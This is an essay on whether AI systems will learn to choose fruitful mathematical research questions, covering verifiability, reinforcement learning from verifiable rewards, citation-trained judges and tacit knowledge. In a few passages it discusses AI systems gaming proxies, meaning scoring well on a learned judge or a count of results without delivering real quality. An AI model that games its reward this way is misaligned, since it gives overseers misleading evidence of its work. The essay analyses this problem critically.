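# Will AI choose fruitful mathematical questions as well as it solves posed problems?

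## Posed problems, research questions and the two forecasts

Proving a conjecture and deciding that it was worth stating are different kinds of mathematical work. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann did the second kind when he suggested, without proof, a pattern in a function that governs the distribution of the prime numbers. Mathematicians worked on the Riemann hypothesis for more than a century and a half without knowing whether it was true. Nobody doubted that it was a good question by November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's AI system, Claude.

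A *posed problem* is a question already stated precisely enough for others to judge an answer right or wrong. *Question selection* is deciding, before anyone knows the answers, which questions, conjectures or definitions deserve attention. AI systems solved many posed problems in 2025 and 2026, including famous ones. Avigad, Buzzard and five other specialists in computer-checked mathematics call AI "remarkably good at proving theorems" in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026). It is much less clear whether AI will become as good at question selection.

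How much that matters depends on what one counts as mathematical progress. In *A New Dawn For Mathematical Progress*, the philosopher Kasirzadeh (2026) distinguishes a "checklist" model, in which progress means proving the items on a human-made list of major problems, from a "generative encounter" model, in which mathematics is open-ended and its direction depends on human purposes and experience. An AI system that proved everything on the list would have done most of the job under the first model, but under the second, someone would still have to draw up the next list.

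### Which stages of research have a right answer

Mathematicians have no standard way of dividing their research into stages. *First Proof* (2026), a test that puts ten research-level questions to AI systems, separates choosing questions, building theories to approach them, and finding answers. It tests only the last, as the easiest to measure. *How AI is reshaping discovery in maths and physics* (Burtsev, He and colleagues, 2026) describes four overlapping phases, from setting the agenda to verifying results. The mathematician Terence Tao follows a problem from its first proof to the textbooks. Together these accounts cover five activities, and researchers move back and forth among them: noticing, defining, conjecturing, proving and explaining.

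Mathematicians have to notice an object of study before there is anything to prove about it. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) uses Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computation as its example. Turing noticed that a clerk mechanically following a rulebook could become a mathematical object, and the theorems came afterwards. Such a step has no known answer to check it against, so a colleague who could have told Turing that a proof was wrong could hardly have told him that he had noticed the wrong thing.

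Defining turns the thing noticed into something exact. A definition can fail by contradicting itself or by describing nothing. Definitions that avoid both problems are better or worse depending on what people can do with them, but none is the true one. Some ideas are useful before anyone has defined them properly. Burtsev and colleagues give the example of Richard Feynman's path integral, which describes quantum systems by adding up everything that could happen. It has inspired new mathematics although nobody has fully defined it. The quality that matters here is *fruitfulness*, meaning how much good further mathematics a question, concept or result leads to. Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, propose a similar test. A newly discovered concept should help to solve an open problem, or else open up new directions and find frequent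 use later. Testing for later use is awkward because the evidence arrives years after the choice.

A conjecture is usually true or false, and a proof or a counterexample may eventually settle which. But its truth is no guide to its *interestingness*, the degree to which mathematicians judge it worth attention. Barkeshli and colleagues show why with a deliberately silly construction, which joins *k* statements in pairs with "and", then joins the results in pairs, and so on. Ignoring small factors, *j* rounds produce *k* raised to the power 2^*j* statements, so three rounds turn ten proved statements into about a hundred million new ones, all true and none worth reading. Programs that generate conjectures have a milder form of the same problem. Burtsev and colleagues report that most of their output is trivial, already known or false, and human experts decide what to pursue.

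Proving has a right answer in the fullest sense. The argument follows from the axioms by the rules of logic or it does not.

Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, calls exposition a much "fuzzier" target than verification, and finds that AI-written proofs often dwell on trivialities while hurrying past the new idea. A readable proof must still be accepted by other mathematicians and go through what Tao calls canonicalization, the slow process in which a result gets "its right proof rather than its first proof" and enters the standard toolkit. The Riemann hypothesis has only begun this process. After the proof appeared, Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist and a leader in computer-checked mathematics, remarked that "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*). The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*,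 would go further and keep the word "proof" for arguments that people can share and understand. Their proposal concerns what mathematicians should value and gives no reason to doubt that the hypothesis is true.

The only stage with a firm right answer comes near the end of the process, after most of the choices that determine whether the work was worth doing. Tao treats theory building as separate from problem solving and at least as important.

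### What Lean certifies

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Computers do the checking because it takes so many steps. *Lean* is a programming language built for this purpose. The user writes a statement and its proof as code, and the computer accepts the proof only if every step is valid.

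The guarantee is strong, but it covers only the statement in the code, and people sometimes write the wrong one. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, the claim that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement in the example is false. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement and would reject only a proof of it. Larger mismatches occur in practice. OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics papers in October 2026, about 290 of them with Lean code. Xena found that in around 38 of those 290, the code does not state the paper's main theorem at all, and that OpenAI had not claimed it did.

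For the Riemann hypothesis, the match is secure. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certifies four things about Alpöge's 17 million lines of code. The code uses the correct statement of the hypothesis, which experts had already vetted as part of Mathlib, Lean's main library. Dozens of people confirmed that the code compiles. Two independent tools found that the theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement, and several separately written checkers accepted the underlying proof. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, adds that the proof uses no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones.

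This procedure does not test whether the theorem matters. Lean would accept a proof that 1 + 1 = 2, or of any of the hundred million "and" statements above, by the same rules as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A certificate also does not explain the proof, and the Lean and Mathlib communities leave it to mathematicians to explain its new ideas.

### Two explanations and two forecasts

The *verifiability explanation*, which the AI researcher Jason Wei put forward in 2025, is the view that AI improves fastest where people or programs can check answers quickly, cheaply and objectively. A *verifier* is any procedure that scores a candidate answer, whether a proof checker, a test or a human referee. With a good verifier, developers can have a system attempt a problem thousands of times, score every attempt, and train it towards those that scored well. Mathematics suits this method better than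 most sciences do, because its experiments run on a computer and don't require waiting for, say, cells to grow. Many who hold this view expect AI systems to move on soon from proving theorems to originating research programmes. Such optimism is common, whatever the reasons for it. Barkeshli and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that they believed AI systems would discover mathematics "very soon", and an interviewee in Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* expected AI "very shortly" to be "robustly superhuman" at what professional mathematicians now do.

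The *taste and tacit-knowledge explanation* is the view that some research judgement comes only with practice and can't be fully written down, and will therefore be hard for AI to acquire. It has roots in the work of the philosopher Michael Polanyi and the mathematician Henri Poincaré. On this view, AI does well on posed problems because people have already chosen them. The essay *What Happens to Mathematicians When AI Can Do the Math?* gives the example of the 23 problems that David Hilbert presented in 1900, which came from one person's informed judgement about which open questions would matter, not from a proof search. *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) also treats recognising which questions matter as the core of research. Burtsev and colleagues think today's systems lack this taste because they have little of the context that makes a question timely. People who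 hold this view usually forecast a lasting gap between solving and choosing, although Burtsev and colleagues say only that the decisive creative leaps are human "for now". Noam Brown of OpenAI also described only the present when he said in August 2026 that the company's Astra model "isn't building new branches of mathematics, or posing interesting new conjectures", as quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge.

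The successes so far fit both explanations equally well. The Riemann hypothesis had a verifier, since its statement was already in Mathlib, and a person had chosen it. A problem with both features cannot show which of them mattered. Tian and Narayanan (2026), in *From Formulation to Articulation*, reviewed recent AI-assisted results in information theory, the mathematics of communication and data compression, and asked who had formulated each question. A person had formulated the question in all 24 entries of their table. The sample is illustrative and comes from one field, and they note that an author who got a question from an AI system may not want to disclose it. Still, the table suggests that the record of solved problems can do little to distinguish between the two views. The two views disagree about work where no person has picked the question and no program can score the choice.

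Neither forecast follows from its explanation alone. If AI improves fastest where checking is easy, and nobody can easily check fruitfulness, then we should expect AI to lag at choosing questions. The verifiability explanation would then support the pessimistic forecast. The optimistic forecast needs a further assumption, either that there is a practical way to verify fruitfulness or that skill trained on proofs carries over to choosing questions. Barkeshli and colleagues write that success in finding a proof can serve as a training signal, but that how to reward a system for creating abstractions or for exploring is still an open research problem. They suggest some candidates, such as how far a new concept shortens existing proofs, or how often people later use it. Each would be a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for a quality that nobody can measure directly, and Tao warns that AI tools are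 especially apt to score well on a proxy without delivering the quality itself.

The pessimistic forecast also needs a further premise, because a machine might learn taste from examples even if mathematicians cannot write it down as rules. Barkeshli and colleagues mention the order of English adjectives. Hardly anyone can state the rules, yet no native speaker says "a fat big cat", and language models get the order right too. For the gap to last, taste must be harder to learn from examples than adjective order is, perhaps because there are too few examples or because the published record leaves out the questions that mathematicians considered and dropped. That may well be so, but someone could accept the whole taste and tacit-knowledge explanation and still expect AI to acquire taste within a few years. The disagreement about the future is therefore mostly about whether fruitfulness can be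 checked or learned.

### A ladder from solving to originating

Researchers have built several scales for AI's part in science, and most of them grade independence. Balko, Grebík and colleagues (2026), in *Bolzano*, rate eight results from their AI system by significance and autonomy, and count five as essentially autonomous. Such ratings indicate who did the work, but a system can score high on autonomy by solving, without help, a problem that a person gave it. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) comes closer to grading the choice of problems, with six levels of autonomy. At level 4, a system formulates subsidiary questions within a broad domain that people have defined. It identifies important problems and creates new concepts by itself only at level 5.

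Tian and Narayanan grade the origin of the question directly. Their lowest grade covers problems that people formulated, and the middle grade covers cases where the AI system materially changed the direction of a human question. For the top grade, the system must start from only broad guidance, find a research question, and explain why it is novel and significant before anyone selects it for study. Restating a human problem or generating a nearby variant does not qualify. The following ladder keeps this emphasis on origin, but gives variants their own step and adds the condition that other people take up the question.

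1. The system solves a problem that someone gave it.
2. It picks sub-questions inside a given problem, such as a lemma to aim for or a reduction to a simpler case.
3. It proposes variants of known questions, for instance by raising the dimension or dropping an assumption.
4. It poses a new question that experts adopt, in the sense that they spend their own time on it.
5. It originates a research programme.

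An *AI-originated research programme* is a connected line of work whose guiding questions and concepts an AI system chose, and which other mathematicians take up for its content. This excludes a set of unrelated conjectures, however good each one is, and a programme that people study only as a curiosity about AI. Barkeshli and colleagues include the ability to produce a research programme among their ten criteria for autonomous discovery. They say it requires both a sense of which statements are within reach and the taste to evaluate them. They also allow for a separate "AI mathematics" that machines find interesting and people do not. Such mathematics would be remarkable, but it would not reach step 5.

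The hardest cases will be those where it is unclear whether the system or a person chose the question. If a system prints a thousand candidate questions and a mathematician spots the one good one, the mathematician chose it. Barkeshli and colleagues' criterion requires the system itself to single out a small number of its proposals as its discoveries. The same rule applies to steps 4 and 5, and a claim to have reached either needs a record of what the people involved asked for and what the system ranked highly before they reacted.

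The forecasts also need dates, which forecasters seldom give. Here, "soon" means that at least one AI-originated research programme exists by the end of 2031, five years from now, and "lasting" means that none exists by the end of 2036. The later date roughly matches Barkeshli and colleagues' report that many in the field predict AI will equal the best mathematicians at many and possibly all tasks within a decade. Both cut-offs are conventions, and because adoption by other mathematicians takes time, the definition somewhat disadvantages the optimists. A first programme in 2029 would refute only the forecast of a lasting gap, while a first programme in 2034 would refute both forecasts.

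## Why ease of checking might bring AI research programmes soon

Some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku may take half an hour to solve but only a minute to check. Jason Wei starts from this difference in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the essay behind the verifiability explanation. His "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify.

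Wei says ease of verification depends on five conditions: people agree on what a good solution is (objective truth), checking one solution takes a few seconds, a checker can handle many solutions at once, its score closely follows real quality (low noise), and the reward ranks solutions instead of only passing or failing them. Wei does not apply these conditions to question selection, but by his definitions, question selection and proving differ greatly in how well they meet them.

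| Condition | Proving a statement already written in Lean | Finding a fruitful question |
|---|---|---|
| Objective truth | Met. Lean accepts the proof or rejects it. | Mostly unmet. Experts agree about famous successes in hindsight, and much less about new questions. |
| Fast checking | Met for most proofs, though not for one with millions of lines. | Unmet. The evidence takes years to arrive. |
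| Checking at scale | Met. Computers can check many proofs at once. | Unmet as long as experts do the judging. |
| Low noise | Met, provided the code states the intended theorem. | Unmet. How much work follows a question also depends on fashion and on who asked it. |
| Graded reward | Unmet for a single attempt, but the average over many attempts gives a grade. | Half met. Fruitfulness comes in degrees, but nobody can read them off in advance. |

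Wei acknowledges that some solutions are harder to check than to propose. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, he writes, but finding out whether it benefits people would take years. Similarly, it is often easy to pose a mathematical question but slow to find out whether it is fruitful.

The evidence for the law is weaker than it looks. Wei points out that most benchmarks proposed for AI are easy to verify, and that AI has solved most of them so far. He also says that a benchmark that failed the first four conditions would struggle to become popular. If so, few well-known tests of hard-to-check work exist on which the law could have failed.

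### How a verifier trains a model

In reinforcement learning, a model improves by trying things and receiving scores. When a verifier gives the scores, developers call the method reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. One round of training a language model to prove theorems goes as follows.

1. The model receives a problem, *x*, and writes *k* separate answers, *y*₁ to *y*ₖ. The answers differ because the model picks its words partly at random.
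2. The verifier gives each answer a reward, *r*ᵢ, which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. The difference is the answer's *advantage*: *A*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ − (*r*₁ + … + *r*ₖ)/*k*.
4. The program adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly, so that answers with a positive advantage become more probable and answers with a negative advantage less so.

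In symbols, the fourth step increases (1/*k*) · Σ *A*ᵢ log π(*y*ᵢ | *x*), where π(*y*ᵢ | *x*) is the probability that the model gives answer *y*ᵢ to problem *x*. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) uses a common refinement, which also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two are correct. The average reward is 0.25, so each correct answer has an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. If only one were correct, its advantage would be +0.875. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the general rule that when *c* out of *k* answers are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 1 − *c*/*k*, so training reinforces correct answers most strongly when they are rare.

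If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The same happens if all eight succeed because, as *VERPO* (2026) notes, a group with identical rewards has no advantages. The sizes of the eight advantages add up to 4 when four answers are correct, 3 when two are, and 0 when none are. The method therefore works best on problems that the model solves about half the time.

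Finding such problems is already a small form of question selection. *AI systems with research taste* (2025), a short note, proposes a system that would do this by asking questions with checkable answers that are as useful as possible for training. It adds that good taste in questions may be much harder to build than good taste in solving. Even if someone built this system, its questions might not be fruitful, because "useful for training" mostly means "of the right difficulty".

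A verifier can also guide a search on one problem, without preparing the model for any others. Google's AlphaEvolve does this by making guesses, scoring them, and developing the better ones. Wei's example is the search for the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of side 1. He expected that within a few years AI would solve every solvable problem that meets all five conditions. *Rethinking Verifiability* separates this kind of search from training on competition problems, where the verifier needs an answer key, which the essay calls "privileged information". Developers have the key during training, but nobody has one for a new problem.

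### A narrow and a broad reading

Wei's law can support either forecast, depending on whether one assumes that today's verifiers are fixed. The narrow reading assumes they are, so it predicts that question selection will lag. Wei himself expects a "jagged edge" of intelligence, with AI much smarter at verifiable tasks than at others. A report from the UK's Academy for the Mathematical Sciences takes a similar view. According to the summary quoted in Tao's *The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world* (2026), human expertise in identifying promising questions will remain essential as AI does more of the technical work.

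Even on this reading, training on proofs teaches some question selection. A long proof needs intermediate lemmas, and a model that picks helpful ones earns more reward. *Rethinking Verifiability* suggests that AI agents could gain by splitting a problem into parts that are easier to check than the whole, and by creating their own checks as they go. This would take a system to the second step of the ladder from solving to originating. However, training rewards a lemma only for helping with one fixed target, while a fruitful idea also helps with problems nobody had in mind.

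The broad reading treats verifiability as something people can improve, a point Wei makes himself. Competition problems are trivial to check because somebody has prepared the answers, and code is easy to check once somebody has written good tests. Similarly, for a question that a mathematician posed in 1990, the mathematics that followed serves as a kind of answer key.

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, built a verifier from citations, which are one trace of what followed from a paper. From 2.1 million papers they made 720,341 pairs, matched by field and date, in which one paper had significantly more citations. They then used the procedure above to train language models to pick the more cited paper from the titles and abstracts, with a reward of 1 for a correct pick. One of their models picked correctly for 89.7% of the mathematics pairs, up from 79.9% before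 training. A pick counted only if the model made it with the papers in both orders. The same model scored 86.5% on mathematics papers from 2025, published after the training data ends.

They next used a trained judge to teach a second model to propose better ideas. The model reads a paper and proposes several follow-up ideas, the judge compares every pair, and each idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. Three other language models, voting by majority, preferred the ideas from the larger of two models trained this way to those from the same model before this training 81.5% of the time. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody carried out the ideas, so the result shows that they appeal to language models but not whether they are any good.

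The judge meets Wei's conditions of speed and scale because researchers have already spent years deciding which papers to cite, and it predicts those decisions in seconds. But it has a serious limitation as a judge of questions because it reads finished abstracts, which usually contain the answer, while researchers have to choose a question before anyone knows the answer.

Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, tested whether a model could predict how often a paper would be cited from only its goal and its idea for reaching that goal. They took these from about 100,000 computer science papers and had their model place each paper in one of five citation bands. It chose the right band 48.0% of the time, compared with 27.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and about 20% for guessing. So an idea gives some indication of a paper's citations before the results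 are known. But the goals came from papers written by people, and the system the researchers then trained proposes an approach to a given goal rather than choosing the goal, which would be closer to question selection.

Developers could use expert preferences instead of citations as the training signal. Experts are too expensive to score every attempt in a training run, so developers usually train a model to imitate their scores. Expert preferences and citations may often favour the same papers. When Tong and colleagues tested their citation-trained model on 611 pairs of papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, it picked the paper with the higher referee scores 88.5% of the time.

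A learned judge only approximates the quality of an idea, so a model that trains hard against it will find ideas that it scores too highly. Rewards based on true answers avoid this risk, as *Structure Over Scale* notes, but developers are still trying to move beyond easily checked tasks. In *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital interviews the team whose model won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sequoia describes the team's methods for hard-to-verify tasks as general-purpose and useful far beyond competitions. As an investor, it has reasons to be enthusiastic, and its description gives no evidence about choosing questions.

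### Trying out a question before committing to it

The best argument for expecting AI research programmes soon is that a system able to prove theorems with little compute could work out for itself what results a question leads to. It would not have to rely on citations and referees' reports, which record what people thought of earlier work.

A mathematician may spend months or years on a new question before learning whether it was worth asking. Taste is valuable largely because exploration takes so much time and effort. If it took much less, a system with mediocre taste could try many questions and keep the ones that turned out well, much as AlphaEvolve does with arrangements of hexagons.

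Proving mathematical results with AI has become cheap. The average result in OpenAI's October 2026 release used the equivalent of roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, put the cost at "very very roughly" $100 to $1,000 per result. For ten earlier results, OpenAI estimates that the computation would cost about $2,000, or $200 each, according to *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

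Suppose, for illustration, that a system has 100 candidate questions and attempts 50 follow-up problems on each, such as special cases, generalisations and consequences for other problems. At $100 to $1,000 each, the 5,000 attempts would cost between $500,000 and $5 million. At three hours each, they would take one copy of the model 625 days, or 300 copies about two days.

However, the estimate is a price per result, and most attempts would fail. OpenAI's model solved or made progress on 372 of about 4,000 problems (9.3%). At that rate, the 5,000 attempts would produce about 465 results, between four and five for each question. If a failure costs as much as a success, including failures would raise the cost per result to about $1,100 to $11,000. The success rate might well be higher in practice, because problems a system has just made up should on average be easier than ones mathematicians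 have already failed to solve. Either way, a large AI company could afford the survey.

Chance would be a bigger problem than cost. Even if all 100 questions were equally good, with a 9.3% success rate on each, the luckiest would typically show ten successes in 50 attempts, about twice the average, and would look like a discovery. The remedy is to make 500 fresh attempts on each of the ten best-looking questions, which would cost as much as the first round. An average question should then show about 47 successes, give or take six or seven, and one that was really twice as good should show about 93.

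So spending more money can reduce the noise, but the example still fails because the count measures the wrong thing. Suppose one question calls for a routine formula in dimension 1, dimension 2 and so on, and the system proves 45 of its 50 follow-ups. Another concerns a puzzling link between two fields and yields only three results, one of which gives mathematicians a new method. A simple count scores the routine question fifteen times higher. If developers then trained a question-posing system on the count, the rule for advantages would make its questions worse. The average of the two scores is 24, so the routine question gets +21 and the better one −21, and the system learns to pose more questions like the routine one. The joined "and" statements that Barkeshli and colleagues construct would score even higher, with 50 out of 50.

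AI systems can already choose mathematical questions and answer them, in a mechanical sense. The mathematician Daniel Litt describes a "slot machine for conjectures" in *The End of Mathematics* (Litt 2026), the written version of a talk. A user asks OpenAI's Codex to pick some conjectures, resolve them and check the work. Litt says that people are producing several short papers a day this way. He doubts that they add much beyond the cost of the computation, and notes that much of this work has no readers, sometimes not even its author. The profession encourages this output by rewarding papers.

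Giving more credit for hard follow-ups is unlikely to repair the count, because difficulty is a poor guide to worth. The mathematician David Bessis ranks as his second-best result a theorem that is "shockingly easy to prove" once the preliminaries are right (Bessis (2026), *The fall of the theorem economy*). Good definitions often make the theorems that follow them easy, so a score that rewarded difficulty would penalise a system for finding such definitions.

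A better fix would count only follow-ups that mathematicians already wanted. Developers could give the solver a new concept, run it again on known open problems, and see whether it solved more of them. Dull theorems would earn no credit, because people had chosen the problems. OpenAI's October release suggests that such links between results are common enough to count. Its proof about Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which asks whether any algorithm can tell if an equation has a solution in fractions, depends on two other new results in the release. Leech and colleagues found that four other papers in the release cite its partial result towards the Riemann hypothesis.

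This repair is expensive, since rerunning all 4,000 problems for each of 100 candidate concepts would take 400,000 attempts and cost $40 million to $400 million. A well-chosen sample would be cheaper, but somebody would have to choose it. The test would also miss any concept whose value lay in opening a new direction, which is what a research programme is supposed to do. Cheap proving therefore makes exploration affordable but doesn't determine what to look for. It could still help a great deal, because a system with some learned sense of what is interesting could use the results of its exploration as evidence, which a mathematician judging a new question usually lacks.

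### The supply of good problems

AI companies also have a growing reason to try. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) describes how AI systems and people who relied heavily on them solved dozens of open problems over a few months in 2026. In September, Tao (2026) warned on Mastodon that mathematicians and AI companies are using up fruitful open problems in a "non-renewable fashion", and that such problems may become scarce.

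Tao argues that mathematicians can run out of promising problems even though the number of possible problems is infinite, just as a country surrounded by ocean can be desperately short of drinking water. Anyone can ask for a very distant digit of pi, but most problems of that kind show no sign of leading to anything else, or are too easy or too hard for anyone to learn much from attempting them. In March, according to OpenAI's *AI is ready for primetime in math and theoretical physics* (2026), Tao described choosing problems as the skill that would become scarce as solving them got easier. By September, Tao was writing that identifying a promising problem now "is the scarce and precious resource".

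The shortage matters to AI companies partly because they use famous problems to show what their models can do. Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, objected to this practice in a declaration published in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). The practice also uses up the supply of famous problems, and the companies are competing to solve the same ones. Litt reports that three groups produced very similar proofs of one conjecture almost simultaneously, and that OpenAI and Anthropic have each replicated results that the other announced. A company whose system posed good questions of its own would have problems that no rival was working on.

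Training also creates demand for new problems. As models improve, they solve more of their training problems on every attempt and stop learning from those problems. But this gives developers little reason to want *fruitful* questions, because problems from Tao's ocean may be good enough for training if they are the right difficulty.

Prestige is the better incentive, if the public and other researchers come to admire good questions as much as famous solutions. To encourage this, Tao has suggested a competition in which AI companies would try to be the first to announce a new mathematical insight. It would need human judges, since no program can yet identify which insights matter. Choosing good questions may also be profitable outside mathematics. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) reasons from AI's progress in verifiable domains to AI research itself,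 where a good sense of what to try next would be worth a great deal to a company.

These incentives will probably lead companies to spend heavily on question-posing systems, which is some reason to expect progress sooner. But they don't make the task easier to check, and they may reduce the material a system could learn from. Tao writes that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a massive AI effort to solve it first, and he fears that mathematicians will stop sharing promising directions. Several of Litt's colleagues have told him they already refuse to discuss work in progress. If that spreads, there will be fewer new examples of human taste to train on.

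The companies do have evidence from their own failures, which other mathematicians lack. OpenAI's model attempted more than 3,600 problems in the October project without producing anything for the release. Tao complained in September that AI companies refuse to disclose their negative results, so others can't tell which problems are still hard. A company that studied its failures closely would know where its solver gets stuck. That would help it find questions that are neither too easy nor hopeless, although it would still have to work out which were worth asking.

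## Why taste and tacit knowledge might keep question choice human

In *L'Invention Mathématique*, the text of a 1908 lecture, Poincaré argued that mathematicians create mainly by choosing. He pointed out that anyone can combine known mathematical facts in new ways, but there are infinitely many combinations and almost all are useless, so the skill lies in picking the useful ones. He thought the best combinations often join facts from distant fields. But he described the rules for picking them as "felt rather than formulated", and he could not imagine a mechanical sieve that would apply them.

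Poincaré spent fifteen days trying to prove that a certain class of functions could not exist. Then one evening he drank black coffee, could not sleep, and by morning had shown that they did. Some time later, on a trip that had made him forget his mathematics, he stepped onto an omnibus and saw that the transformations behind these functions were the same as those of non-Euclidean geometry. From these experiences, he guessed that the unconscious mind combines ideas blindly, and that a sense of beauty lets only the harmonious combinations reach consciousness. If he was right, a machine could do the combining, and all the difficulty would lie in selecting the harmonious results.

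In *A Mathematician's Apology* (1940), the number theorist G. H. Hardy called a theorem "serious" if it connects significant mathematical ideas. As *Flood and Harvest* (2026) recounts, his example of mathematics that is genuine and correct but not serious was chess problems.

In *Problem Solving*, the chemist turned philosopher Michael Polanyi (1957) called recognising a good problem before solving it "a discovery in its own right". An investigator has to guess at something hidden but within reach, compare its difficulty with their own ability, and judge whether the answer would be worth the talent, labour and money. Scientists do this daily, and fairly reliably. Polanyi also observed that nothing is a problem in itself. A chess problem means nothing to a chimpanzee, may be too easy to interest a grandmaster, and absorbs only a player of about the right strength. So a very strong AI system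 could not just copy human choices, since many questions that suit people would be too easy for it.

Polanyi's argument for tacit knowledge starts from a puzzle in Plato's *Meno*. If you know what you are looking for, there is no problem to solve, and if you don't know, you can't expect to find it. Yet people do find good problems. In a passage of *The Tacit Dimension* that *more Meno* reproduces, Polanyi concludes that they must know important things they cannot put into words.

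Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, thought Polanyi's puzzle had a simpler answer. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) reports his view that a searcher needs only a way to produce candidates and a test for recognising a solution. Someone hunting for a counterexample to a conjecture, for example, can test each candidate without knowing in advance which one will work. *Polanyi on the Meno Paradox* (2022) likewise argues that the puzzle gives no reason to believe in tacit knowledge. These replies deal well with posed problems, which come with a test, but someone choosing a question has no test to apply, so the puzzle remains in that case.

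William Thurston, who won the Fields Medal in 1982, argued in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994) that mathematicians produce human understanding, much of which never reaches paper. He objected to the popular picture of mathematicians going from definitions to theorems to proofs because it doesn't explain where the questions come from. A specialist can often explain a new proof to a colleague in minutes, with gestures and drawings, when the same proof would fill an hour's talk or a paper of 15 to 20 pages. As a student, Thurston asked around to learn which results counted as established. Some had no written source, and some published theorems were "generally known to be false". An AI system trained only on the papers would miss which unwritten results mathematicians accept and which published ones they reject.

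Taste also involves many different qualities. In *What is good mathematics?* (2007), Tao lists 21 qualities that good mathematics can have, including rigour, beauty, usefulness, vision and taste, and finds no agreed way to rank them. He argues that the best work is part of a longer development that leads to good mathematics of many other kinds. Nobody can predict this with certainty, but he thinks mathematicians have an undefinable sense of when a piece of work is "on to something".

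### What chess engines learned without rules

None of these writers showed that a machine could not acquire such a sense. Poincaré's doubt about a mechanical sieve assumes that somebody would have to write down its rules. Polanyi mentioned machines that learn by trial and error, keeping the habits that succeed, but set them aside.

Programs of that kind now play chess far better than people do. *Lessons from Chess* (Leykekhman, 2026) describes how AlphaZero, from Google DeepMind, started with only the rules and played millions of games against itself. Its neural network gives each position *s* a value *v*(*s*) between −1 (a certain loss) and +1 (a certain win). When a game ends with result *z* (−1, 0 or +1), training adjusts the network to make (*z* − *v*(*s*))² smaller for the positions in that game. If the network gave a position 0.2 and the player went on to win, the error is 0.8² = 0.64,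 and training raises the value of that position and of others like it. The network also learns which moves are worth examining, all without anyone explaining what a good position looks like.

The essay *What a Chess Engine Knows About Taste* defines mathematical taste as a learned, partly tacit prediction of which problems, definitions and directions will prove fruitful. It argues that strong chess players win by seeing sooner which moves deserve calculation, not by calculating more, and that taste does the same for research questions. AlphaZero revived a class of sacrifices that human players had long dismissed as unsound, and grandmasters who studied its games then changed their own judgement. So a program learned a skill that nobody could put into rules and improved on it, and human players learned some of the improvement from it.

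This badly weakens the inference from "tacit" to "unlearnable". Chuma and colleagues make a related point about DeepMind's systems from AlphaGo, which plays Go, to AlphaProof, which proves theorems. In these systems, a network proposes moves or proof steps, and an exact test checks the outcome. The judgement that guides the search is stored in the network's numerical parameters, and nobody can read it off as a set of rules. These systems therefore have tacit knowledge too, at least in the sense that they use knowledge nobody has stated.

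A machine might even have an advantage. In a comment on Woit's *Will Machines Have Good Mathematical Taste?* (2022), Eric Lehman suggested that anticipating which mathematics will be useful may depend on knowing what was useful before, and no person can read as much as a large model.

### Mathematics has no checkmate

The usual reply is that mathematics, unlike a game, has no win condition. If a research question *q* replaces the position *s* in the chess formula, *v*(*q*) predicts how fruitful the question will be. Training would then need a result *z* for each question, which the rules of mathematics do not supply. Leykekhman notes that a player can test a new chess idea in a game, while the value of a new mathematical idea is less clear. Some mathematical ideas take a long time to be accepted, and others disappear.

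Barkeshli and colleagues argue that a game or a specified theorem comes with a reward fixed in advance, but mathematicians often have to find the statement as well as the proof. One substitute for a fixed reward is to reward a system whenever it reaches a state it has not seen before. This works for mazes but not for mathematics, where most new states are dull. *Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system* (2026) describes discovery as partly competitive and partly collaborative, so developers cannot easily turn it into a contest between two copies of a program.

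Leykekhman would like someone to try the AlphaZero approach by giving an AI system Euclid's postulates and no human proofs, then watching what mathematics it develops. But the postulates do not determine which of their consequences matter, and he wonders whether the result might be a completely alien mathematics.

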